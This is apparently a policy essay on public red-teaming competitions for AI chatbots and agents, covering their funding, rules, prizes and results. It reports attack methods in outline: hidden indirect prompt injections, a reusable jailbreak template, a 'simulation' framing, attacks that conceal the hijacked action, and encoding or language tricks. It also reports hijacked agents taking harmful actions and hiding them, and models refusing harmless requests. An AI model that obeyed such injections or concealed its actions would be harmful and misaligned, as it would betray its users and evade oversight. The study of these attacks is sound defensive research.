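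The benchmark shows that a low success rate can be misleading. Gray Swan and UK AISI selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. The competition's rates are far lower because they include every failed attempt, while the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked once.

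Indirect injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. These averages are counted differently from the ranking by model, so they shouldn't be compared with the 1.47% and 6.49%. The gap between indirect and direct attacks is still large enough to make indirect injection an obvious subject for its own competition.

### The late 2025 competition

The next large agent competition tested only indirect injection, and attacks usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a screen. Dziemian and colleagues write that Gray Swan designed the scenarios with UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, but in their note on who did what, they credit OpenAI only with comments on the paper and don't mention Amazon. They credit Meta with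 help on the scenarios, Anthropic with design suggestions, and UK AISI and CAISI with comments on the scenarios and scoring.

Gray Swan wrote the paper and supplied nine of its 31 authors. Another 17 came from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all had models in the test, and five came from the two government institutes.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The organisers left the first wave of four scenarios out of the final results, which cover the other 37. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 and against Opus in 13.

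The table compares this competition with the one in spring and with the Arena's first contest. The figures for the first contest come from Gray Swan (2024).

| | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chatbots | Agents, by direct and indirect attack | Agents, by indirect attack only |
| Prize pool | $40,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | 631 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
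| Models | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 100,000 | 1.8 million | 272,000 |

The 2025 competition with the larger prize pool also drew more participants, and in both competitions the prizes came to about $86 per participant. The prizes may not explain the difference in turnout, because the spring competition also ran for longer and let people attack an agent simply by talking to it, which is easier to learn. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence from software bounties that more money brings in few new people.

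The requirement to hide the attack greatly lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer passed the concealment check in just over half of those cases. Opus took the action in roughly 2% of attempts and passed the check in about a quarter of those. The rates of harmful action are more relevant to the many users who would be harmed whether or not the agent admitted what it had done. In seven scenarios, the judges checked only the action.

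More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, though, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

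### What one sponsor's money finds for the others

After the competition, Gray Swan selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian (2026) overstates this result in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* by concluding that someone who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything, since 44% is less than half and the set included only 44 attacks on Opus. But the pattern is a good argument for pooling, because an attack that people worked hard to find against one sponsor's model is likely to expose weaknesses in other companies' models, and those companies would not have found the attack by testing a weaker model alone.

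For every model, the number of successful attacks also rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, and Dziemian saw no sign of a plateau. The discovery of software flaws usually slows within weeks of a programme's launch, so this looks like evidence that agents are different.

The straight line may partly reflect people reusing old ideas. The organisers added new scenarios partway through, so the target changed. They also removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so an old attack with a few words changed counted as a new success. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the most widely effective family, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation. With small changes, those attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting new kinds of attack over time, against scenarios that did not change, would settle the question.

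### Why the rates don't measure real-world risk

A company can't predict how many break-ins to expect by multiplying 0.5% by the number of emails its agent reads. Dziemian argues that even this rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but almost all of those inputs will be harmless, and no competition measures how often criminals attack.

The attackers could also see the conversation and the target action, but a real attacker who wanted an agent to hide a particular email would first have to learn that the email exists and how the agent's software identifies it.

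Other rules limited the attackers. They had a single turn, so they could not build up to the harmful request over several messages. Gray Swan's general Arena rules also required people to write every attack by hand, while a criminal can generate thousands automatically.

Criminals can also practise in private and send out only the attack that worked. If they tried 200 versions, its success rate could be far above the average for all 200. When Gray Swan tried the selected attacks on Qwen3 VL, 53% succeeded. That rate is inflated because some of the attacks had already beaten that model, but a criminal would choose attacks in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, which is true of the average attempt but not of a proven attack that someone reuses.

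Participants could also choose which models to attack. In the spring competition they made 118,905 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 13,958 on OpenAI's o3, which was added late. By then they had practiced on other models for weeks, which may have raised the attack success rate against o3. In the later competition, most models were each attacked by 130 to 160 people, so attention was more even.

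Test settings also affect the results. In the late 2025 competition, the organisers switched off reasoning for most models to make the comparison fairer with models that lack it, but it stayed on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When Gray Swan later tried the selected attacks on Kimi K2 both ways, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Each attack in the competition also ran only once, although the same text sometimes fails on a second try against the same model.

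An overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it called tools. A company that uses Gemini for only one of these tasks should use the rate for that task instead of the overall 8.5%.

The rates are more useful for comparing models that faced the same tasks. The rules alone are unlikely to explain large differences, such as the one between Opus and Gemini. Small differences, such as the one between 1.47% and 1.61% in the spring ranking, are little help in deciding which model a company should trust.

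### The repeat rounds of 2026

Gray Swan planned to repeat the indirect injection competition every quarter but has run it more often. It held a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*. Frequent rounds are valuable because developers replace their models every few months, and a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date.

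Gray Swan planned new scenarios and newer models for each round, so a lower attack success rate in August than in April would not prove that agents had become safer. The new scenarios might have been harder for attackers.

The organisers could get a cleaner comparison by running old attacks on new models, but this can favour the newer models. Of the attacks selected in late 2025, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google had probably made real progress, but the set included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had had the chance to develop any against Gemini 3 Pro. A fair test of the newer model would give people time to attack it directly.

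### IPI Black

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black (IPI Black). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios were due each week until 2 November, Kahn reports. An earlier version of the Arena's home page listed Gray Swan's total payouts to that point as just over $350,000.

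Apart from the money, IPI Black differs from the 2025 competitions in its sponsors and its targets. All four sponsors that Kahn names are AI developers, whereas UK AISI helped pay for both earlier agent competitions. The targets should also be more realistic, because participants attack models inside "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. The earlier competitions simulated the tools for many tasks. A successful attack in IPI Black should therefore reveal more about products that people use, though it may be harder to tell whether the model or the software around it was at fault.

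Gray Swan's *Latest News* page announces the launch, and Reflection's November report describes the challenge as still running, but neither gives results. There is no evidence yet on whether a pool of this size brings harder attacks or only more of them. The most useful figures would be the share of scenarios in which each model failed and the number of different methods that worked, since total attempts can rise simply because more people take part.

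Reflection co-sponsored IPI Black and also entered its own model, Beam. It had good reason to want people to attack Beam, because its own tests used a single fixed message and, as Reflection warns, don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. That message hijacked Beam in 3.1% of cases on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. After Reflection added a short instruction telling the agent to treat tool output as data, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero.

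Reflection, which sponsored and entered the competition, also paid its organiser, Gray Swan, to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that adapts and makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry, including those for indirect injection, Shade eventually found an attack that worked.

### How Gray Swan makes its money

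Besides the public Arena, Gray Swan runs its private arenas for developers and sells two security products, Shade and Cygnal. Cygnal monitors agents in use and tries to block attacks. The company has raised $40 million in a funding round led by the investment firms Wing Venture Capital and Madrona, with money from the venture arms of Snowflake and Samsung, among others. By comparison, the three competitions in the table and IPI Black offered about $550,000 in prizes in total, and sponsors paid much of that.

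The Arena is worth more to Gray Swan than those sums suggest, because it supplies the other parts of the business. According to Reflection's report, Gray Swan trained Shade partly on attack techniques from the Arena. The rules of the spring 2025 competition included a promise that the company would not train its own defences on participants' attacks. They don't rule out training Shade, which is a tool for attacking, though participants may not have noticed the difference.

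Gray Swan also uses the Arena to find skilled people. The top ten in the spring competition won fast-tracked job interviews with the company and UK AISI. Between the big events, Gray Swan sets new challenges every Wednesday in its *Proving Ground*, and presents them as practice for the prize competitions and a route to paid security work. The relaunched Arena adds training certificates and a way for top performers to join private tests.

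Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a network of more than 23,000 people, and Kahn reports about 15,000 in Gray Swan's online chat community. The late 2025 competition had 464 participants, which is the more relevant figure for a sponsor.

Gray Swan tells developers that they can also cite the Arena's findings in safety reports and submissions to regulators. The results help Gray Swan sell its own products too. Dziemian's article on the late 2025 competition ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of the company's testing and monitoring tools.

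### HackAPrompt 2.0

Like Gray Swan, Learn Prompting, a company that teaches people to use language models, runs competitions with developers' money. In 2025 it launched HackAPrompt 2.0 with OpenAI as the main sponsor and more than $100,000 in prizes. One track offered $50,000 for jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. The other offered $60,000 and covered agents among other subjects, according to Yanni in *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*.

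Yanni also thanks other sponsors, including Cato Networks, which later ran its own contest for AgentSense. The list includes no government body or second developer of leading models, so OpenAI had more weight among the sponsors than any single developer had in the spring 2025 competition. The prizes were also more lighthearted, with money for the shortest, funniest and strangest jailbreaks.

Yanni encourages beginners by pointing to a winner of the first HackAPrompt who had a background in psychology and biology and later won $23,000 in Anthropic's test of its classifiers, over 40% of the total Anthropic paid out in that test. The field is open to people without technical training, but the example also suggests that organisers who seem to attract separate crowds may be competing for some of the same few experts.

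## What do governments pay for, and what do they want from it?

Governments usually don't sell AI models, so they can pay for a test without a commercial stake in the result. But they have policies to defend and domestic industries to promote, and their priorities can change after an election.

### Funder, judge, convener and customer

Governments can fund a test, as UK AISI did for the spring 2025 competition, and they can act as judges, as UK AISI and its American counterpart did in the same competition. They can also set rules that a company hoping to advertise the outcome would dislike. In a separate series of generative AI challenges, for example, NIST forbids participants to use their rankings in advertisements.

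A government can act as a convener by persuading competing companies to enter the same test. The White House did this in 2023 for a large public event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Convening may cost very little, but few other organisations can do it.

Governments are also customers, and can test systems they use or may buy. Hack the Pentagon, for example, tested websites that the Department of Defense already ran. For AI, much of this work seems to happen in private. A US taskforce set up in late 2024 includes the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories, and NIST says the members will run joint red-teaming exercises. Agencies have a good reason for secrecy, since a list of weaknesses in software they depend on would help their enemies, but it also means that other users of the same software don't learn about those weaknesses from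 the tests.

### The Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON

The 2023 event was the first large public test of several companies' language models. AI Village, which runs AI events at the convention, organised it with two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the models' developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

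The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sponsored the event, but the office's standing probably mattered more than any money it gave. A month earlier, the big AI companies had promised the White House that they would submit their models to outside scrutiny, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. The event gave them a public way to do so.

The contest's scope reflected the sponsor's interests. The organisers matched each of the 21 tasks to principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House policy document. Contestants tried to make a model invent a US law, reveal a hidden credit card number, or claim that some groups of people were worth less than others. They had 50 minutes, and seven judges scored their entries, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023).

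The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702, which is 42% of submissions and 15% of all conversations. The slides give a success rate of 45%, which doesn't follow from those totals, perhaps because the judges had not yet graded every entry.

The full report came out in April 2024. Its main finding was that chatbots were fairly hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to lead into mistakes. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for invented geography, 45% for false legal information and 20% for excusing human rights violations. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a false claim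 worked much better, because the model often accepted the claim and elaborated on it. Ordinary users can do this by accident.

### What critics said about it

The published data did not show which company's model had produced each answer, so the public could not use it to choose between chatbots. The models were not comparable anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete services with extra layers of protection, according to the report's summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

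Two of the companies, Google and Cohere, also had employees among the report's authors, and every partner saw the report before publication. The authors said they worked independently. Hiding the vendors' names probably made the companies more willing to take part, but it also spared them embarrassment.

The time limit is another reason to be cautious about the rates. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that a Stanford student, Cody Ho, entered five times and had two of the four winning scores. Other contestants might also have done better with more practice, so the rates may be a better measure of the first hour of an attack than of what a persistent attacker could do.

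*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism, based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It argues that such events teach people how models fail and let them evaluate systems companies have already built, but don't let them shape systems still in development. This seems true of DEF CON, where 2,244 people got some practice testing models but had no say in whether companies released them.

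### From chatbots to agents

In one of the 21 tasks, the model played a systems administrator at a fictional company, and the contestant had to talk it into granting administrator rights. More than half of the entries for this task and the credit card task succeeded. The chatbot only had to agree to the change, but an agent with the right tools could make it.

None of the tasks involved instructions hidden in an email or web page, so the 580 failures provide no evidence about indirect prompt injection, which later became the main concern with agents. The event's format has stayed relevant longer than its findings. Gray Swan's competitions use much the same format, but they let people attack for weeks and publish results for most models by name.

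DEF CON's 2024 event depended less on the White House than the first one did. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "less flashy and more procedural". Participants looked for general flaws in a single open model, OLMo, instead of collecting individual prompts that produced bad answers. They used Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI, so the UK government contributed to the event by paying for a tool.

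Charities and donors filled some of the gaps in both years. SeedAI flew 220 students from 18 states to the 2023 event, and NVIDIA gave each of the three listed winners a graphics card worth $4,500. The prizes totaled $13,500, or about $6 per participant, compared with about $86 in Gray Swan's 2025 agent competitions. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that makes OLMo, worked with the nonprofit UL Research Institutes to review the reports, some of which earned payments. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes the workload this created and says that other staff acted as ombudspeople for participants. This was a sensible precaution because a nonprofit developer judging flaws in its own model has much the same conflict of interest as a company.

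### The American report that never appeared

In autumn 2024 Humane Intelligence ran two linked exercises for the US government. The first was part of NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, and any adult living in the United States could join online. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled.

Testers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner give harmful advice and a travel adviser state falsehoods. The plot twists stood in for private or dangerous information, so NIST could invite the public to take part without asking anyone to handle such information. An application also failed if it withheld information it was allowed to give, so a developer could not do well by making it refuse everything.

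The second exercise took place that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first exercise. Four companies had volunteered AI products related to office work, with features such as answering questions from documents and generating video. The testers attacked these products and also assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming. A report on the results would therefore have covered the quality of the government's work as well as the companies'.

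About 40 testers found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The government never published the report. Wired brought the story to wider attention in August 2025. One participant confirmed it in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), writing that the report was due in January 2025 and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions". Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in the month the report was due.

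The timing fits The Decoder's account of political pressure, but it would also fit an agency that had stopped approving documents while it waited for new leaders. Some of the project's work did come out under the new administration. In November 2025 NIST (2025) published results from the pilot that included the online exercise, but labelled the applications in its example results only A, B and C. A month earlier, Kennedy and colleagues had described the CAMLIS exercise, which took place in October 2024, and still called the government partner "undisclosed".

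Whatever the reason, other companies could not check their own products for the 139 weaknesses. NIST had no product at CAMLIS, yet the report didn't appear, which is some evidence against expecting a payer with no product in a test to publish more than a developer would.

### Singapore's tests in regional languages

Singapore has used public money to test how models behave in Asian languages, which American developers may neglect. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a first challenge with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. More than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for cultural stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

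The second challenge, in January 2026, was smaller and closer to a test of agents. Institutes in 14 countries nominated just over 80 people, who attacked seven simulated applications for three hours and won only token prizes. They had to extract a hidden code from each application, first in English and then separately in a regional language such as Khmer, Thai or Hindi. Some applications could use tools. In one, testers got a simulated vending machine to sell a drink at a price they had made up.

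The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, from IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026).

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Using gaps in the application's grasp of a language | 48% | 59% |
| Changing the spelling, encoding or format of a request | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or cultural cues | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

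IMDA concludes that the applications were more vulnerable in regional languages to most types of attack. But in the figures, the difference is large for only one type and moderate for another. Technical disguises worked about equally well in both, and cultural cues worked better in English. The same people also attacked the same seven applications in both languages, so what they learned in one may have helped them in the other.

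In one case, a tester needed 58 attempts to get a code out of an application in English, but only one attempt with the same question in Khmer. Methods that worked in Vietnamese did not work as well in Malay, which suggests that developers have to test each language separately. They may not do this for languages with few paying customers unless a government or charity pays for it.

IMDA describes itself as an economic developer, a regulator and a promoter of digital inclusion, and these aims can conflict. The two models behind the applications were Google's Gemma and SEA-LION, which comes from the national research programme AI Singapore. IMDA's success rates combine the two, so readers can't tell which model did better. Both models were fairly small, so the rates may not apply to the strongest ones.

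### The UK's arena for agents

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research, has a much more expensive plan, the £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme. The agency is also known as ARIA but is unrelated to NIST's programme of the same name. Scaling Trust is meant to produce tools that let AI agents deal safely with other agents they have no reason to trust. People need somewhere to attack these tools, so in March 2026 the agency asked for bids to build and run an online Arena.

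ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sets aside about £10 million for the contract over three years, with a first term of one year. The tentative plan for prizes was £250,000 a quarter, split among the current challenges, plus a £1 million grand prize each season. If a season lasts a year, the prizes would total about £2 million annually. IPI Black, Gray Swan's largest competition, offered $300,000.

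In a typical challenge, several agents would each receive a task and a security policy, such as a rule against leaking certain data, and then interact. Standard entrants would earn points for completing the task and for following the policy. Red-team entrants would try only to make other agents break their policies.

Unlike HackMyClaw, the Arena gives agents a separate score for usefulness. An agent that never talks to the others would leak nothing, but it would score badly on usefulness.

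In one proposed challenge, two agents try to find the items that appear on both of their private lists. They lose points if either learns anything else about the other's list. Cryptographers already know how to do this, but the agents would have to work out for themselves that cryptography would help.

The agency would choose the challenges and the contractor would build and run them. New code for the Arena would be open source by default. All results, including transcripts, would eventually be public, which is more than most developers share. The agency was also willing to consider a safe harbour protecting the contractor from the legal consequences of participants' attacks.

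ARIA still has a stake in the outcome. It funds many of the tools that the Arena will test, and one stated purpose of tracking scores over time is "to show the impact of the program". It would also decide each quarter which challenges to add or retire. Rising scores would therefore be hard to interpret unless some challenges stayed the same, although outsiders could check the open transcripts.

Testing was scheduled to start in July, with a full launch in October 2026. On its *Scaling Trust* page, ARIA now links to a website for the Arena and promises a multi-million-pound prize pool. The page doesn't name the contractor or give any results. The request for bids forbade publicity about the award without ARIA's consent, which may be why the contractor's name is hard to find.

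### Public interest and political interest

CAISI receives attack strategies from the late 2025 competition without paying for the prizes. It plans to use the strategies to improve its own security tests and to advise on the design of later competitions. This is good value for the public, since old attacks soon go out of date.

In the same article, CAISI also cites its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found them more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models, and more easily tricked into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. Companies considering a cheap Chinese model need this information. But the US government also wants American models to win customers, so it has a reason to look hardest for flaws in foreign ones.

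The competition that CAISI joined is a useful check because the attackers did not know whose model they faced. They succeeded more often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than against the Chinese model Kimi K2. CAISI may well be right about DeepSeek, since its own comparison covered different models, but a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whether its agents are secure. A government comparison would be more persuasive if it regularly included domestic models that did badly.

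Elections can change what a government wants to know. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies building the most advanced models to red-team them and report the results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That year the American and British institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names. The 2023 DEF CON tasks included discrimination and political misinformation, while CAISI's recent work on agents focuses on hijacking. That change is partly a reasonable response to agents, which can do more damage than chatbots, but it probably also reflects the new administration's priorities.

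Even after the change, the government has shown some support for testing. The Decoder points out that new federal guidelines called for the kind of red-teaming done at CAMLIS while the report on that exercise remained unpublished. Officials may support testing in general but dislike particular findings, especially those a previous administration paid for.

A government can also cut a programme's funding before it produces comparable results. ARIA's contractor has only one guaranteed year, and the agency can decline to extend the contract. This protects taxpayers if the contractor does poor work, but it also makes it easy for a later government to save money by ending the programme. Singapore has run two challenges, but the first tested for stereotypes and the second for leaked data, so the results can't show whether models became safer in between.

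## How do prizes and rules steer what testers look for?

Prize rules are the main way testers learn what a sponsor values. UK AISI and AI developers funded the spring 2025 competition, which offered five kinds of prize, according to Gray Swan's rules.

| Prize | Total | How to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Most successes | $86,000 | Rank among the top 40, 60 or 100 people, depending on the ranking |
| Share of a pool | $45,000 | Score any success that counts towards the pool, which all such successes share equally |
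| First to finish | $25,800 | Be the first to make one model fail on all of a wave's behaviours ($300 each time) |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | Rank among the top 20 people at finding harmless requests that a model refuses |
| First success | $5,000 | Be among the first 50 newcomers to succeed ($100 each) |

### Paying for quantity and speed

Half the money went to the people with the most successes, but each person could score only once for each combination of behaviour and model. With 44 behaviours and 22 models, the highest possible score was 968. This limit stopped people from climbing the ranking by repeating one easy attack, and pushed them to try every model and behaviour. It also gave them little reason to look for a second way to cause the same failure.

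The quickest way to collect successes was to find one attack that worked almost everywhere. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a template that attackers could reuse by changing only the harmful request. The template made Gemini 1.5 Flash fail on 58% of behaviours and Llama 3.3 70B on 33%. Developers need to know about such general weaknesses, but a sponsor may pay for hundreds of successes from one idea.

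The rules required each person's entries on needless refusals to be meaningfully different from each other, regardless of the model. The same rule for attacks would have produced more variety, but someone would have had to compare tens of thousands of entries.

The top five people had the same number of successes, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. First place paid $2,000 and fifth paid $1,000, but the other prizes had a larger effect on what each person earned. The five people's total winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, and the person in fourth place earned the most. Most of the other prizes also favoured people who finished early.

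Paying for speed gets the sponsor results sooner and settles ties without a judge. But it discourages testers from spending a week on an idea that may not work, and such an idea might lead to an attack nobody else has thought of.

### Paying for difficulty, brevity and severity

The $300 prizes for finishing first favoured harder problems, because a contestant had to solve a wave's most difficult behaviour as well as its easy ones. Microsoft's email contest, LLMail-Inject, rewarded difficulty more directly by giving bonus points to the first teams to solve a level and to teams that solved levels few others could, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). The second bonus steers teams towards hard levels without the organisers having to decide in advance which ones are hard.

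Microsoft offered $6,000 in prizes for a second round and added a filter designed to block the first round's successful attacks and paraphrases of them, so contestants had to find new attacks to win. Such a filter is useful to a sponsor that wants new kinds of attack, although the organiser has to update it for every round.

Another contest rewarded short attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some of them in a contest with more than 500 participants and a $20,000 prize pool. The shortest successful text on each challenge won $200, and a contestant could take the lead from another by finding a shorter one. Each success also scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the text, and the highest total score won $8,000.

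Under that formula, an attack of 150 tokens scored 4,850 points and one of 50 tokens scored 4,950. Cutting two-thirds of the text added only 100 points, while solving another challenge added almost 5,000. The best strategy was to solve as many challenges as possible and shorten the attacks later. The $200 prizes gave contestants a reason to return to challenges they had already solved, which they did not have in the spring competition.

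Nasr and colleagues wanted the penalty for length to encourage innovation. It may also lead contestants to cut an attack down to the part that works, which would help whoever has to fix the agent. But, as in Huntr's game, it gives contestants less reason to try longer attacks.

The $8,000 first prize was 40% of the pool, whereas the top earner in the spring competition received about 5% of its pool. A large first prize can persuade a few experts to work long hours, but most people will soon see that they can't win it. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used to compare people with an automated attacker.

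None of these contests paid more for a more harmful result. In the spring competition, getting an AI homework helper to write a student's whole assignment counted as much as getting an AI medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. Developers' bounties pay by severity because staff assess each report, but assessing 62,000 successful attacks this way would be impractical. But Gray Swan wrote the behaviours itself, so it could have set a payment for each one in advance.

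### What the prizes cost per attempt

These contests look extremely cheap when the prize money is divided by the number of attempts. The table treats the two rounds of LLMail-Inject separately. The count of second-round submissions comes from the organisers' paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025).

| Contest | Prizes | Attempts | Successes | Prizes per attempt | Prizes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
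| Spring 2025 agent competition | $171,800 | 1,800,000 | 62,000 | 9.5 cents | $2.77 |
| Late 2025 indirect injection competition | $40,000 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 14.7 cents | $4.63 |
| LLMail-Inject, first round | $10,000 | 370,724 | – | 2.7 cents | – |
| LLMail-Inject, second round | $6,000 | 90,916 | – | 6.6 cents | – |

These figures leave out most of the cost, including model calls, building the simulated tools, judging, staff and repairs. Model calls alone may cost nearly as much as the prizes. Irarrázaval paid about 8 cents in model calls for each email to HackMyClaw, and at that price the spring competition's attempts would have cost $144,000.

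The participants' time is missing too, and nobody has published how many hours they spent. If an average attempt took one minute, the spring competition took 30,000 hours of work, and the prizes paid less than $6 an hour.

Organisers rarely publish their other costs either. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises on early language models, including the 2023 event at DEF CON, and found no complete account of the money spent on any of them. They point out that disclosing spending is much less risky than publishing attacks, and that without these figures an outside group can't tell whether it could afford to run its own test.

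Even complete costs would not show which contest was the best value, partly because the contests counted attempts differently. The late 2025 figure is based on every chat. Dividing the same $40,000 by the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging gives 59 cents per attack.

A low price per success may also just reflect a weak target. At 14.7 cents an attempt, a success in the late 2025 competition cost about $30 against Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.70 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The expensive successes were probably better value, because attacks that beat Opus usually worked on several other models too.

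The cost per successful attack also depends on the attackers' skill and effort. In one challenge run by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9% of the time without a defence and 24% of the time with a filter meant to stop them. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or the same people had practised on one before trying the other, rather than because the filter made the agent easier to attack. A sponsor that judged the contest by cost per success would have concluded that the defended agent was better value to test.

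### Who earns the money

Gray Swan paid 161 people in the spring competition, or about 8% of the participants. The average payment was about $1,070, but the top ten received about $53,700 in total, leaving the other 151 an average of roughly $780. Up to 50 of those 151 may have won little more than the $100 prize for newcomers. Gray Swan did not pay out total earnings below $100 but carried them over to later competitions.

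The highest total among the top ten was $9,262, which would be good pay for a month's work in most countries. But nobody could count on earning that much, and the person in ninth place earned $2,555 after 843 successes.

Pay can be even lower over a longer period. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* reports that Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at the games company Blizzard, made $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, which works out to less than $10 per challenge.

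LLMail-Inject had even fewer paid places, dividing its $10,000 among the top four of 224 teams, with $4,000 for first place and $1,000 for fourth. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) also promised the winning teams a chance to present with the organisers at an academic conference, which may be worth more than $1,000 to someone starting a research career.

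The job interviews that Gray Swan and UK AISI offered to the top ten in the spring competition had a similar appeal. A job is worth far more than any of the prizes, so the offer may have kept people working after they could no longer win a large one. It also favoured people who could spend a month collecting successes, which is harder for some good security researchers because they already have full-time jobs.

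### The charge of cheap labour

*Bounty Everything* criticised software bounties as gig work, and a similar complaint applies to public testing of AI agents. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that red-teaming is labour done by particular people under particular conditions, and that the public knows very little about how it is done. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public in red-teaming events is being protected or used as a resource.

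The spring competition gives some support to the second view. More than 90% of participants won no cash, and the AI developers that co-sponsored the competition received everyone's attacks. These companies could have afforded to hire more testers.

The testers' own reasons weaken the charge. Bettridge told Forbes that he began jailbreaking models for fun, partly because he was sceptical of AI and enjoyed seeing it fail. Later he came to think the work was important. He also had a salary from Blizzard, so he did not depend on the prizes.

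Several winners of LLMail-Inject said they had enjoyed it, and one compared it to solving a puzzle. Two of the four winning teams came from the security company Trend Micro, and both said the contest was useful for their work. But Microsoft asked for comments from the top four teams and chose which other feedback to publish. People who gave up might have described the contest differently.

Unpaid puzzle-solving seems fair when people know the odds and can stop at any time. The complaint is more serious if a developer uses a contest to avoid paying for expert work it needs. Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work, although he thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become competent fairly quickly. If skilled testers are getting scarce, sponsors may have to pay them for their time as well as for their successes.

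### What the rules leave out

The targets in a contest depend on who provides access. In the spring competition, they came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. An organiser can add any model that is on public sale or free to download, as Gray Swan did with Chinese models. But it needs a bank's permission to test an assistant that the bank has built on one of those models and given access to its records. It also needs a developer's permission to test models that the developer uses only internally.

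Slow attacks rarely win prize money. Someone might plant false information in an agent's memory that the agent doesn't use for a month, but a three-week contest would end before then. The single-turn limit in the late 2025 competition also ruled out attacks that take several turns.

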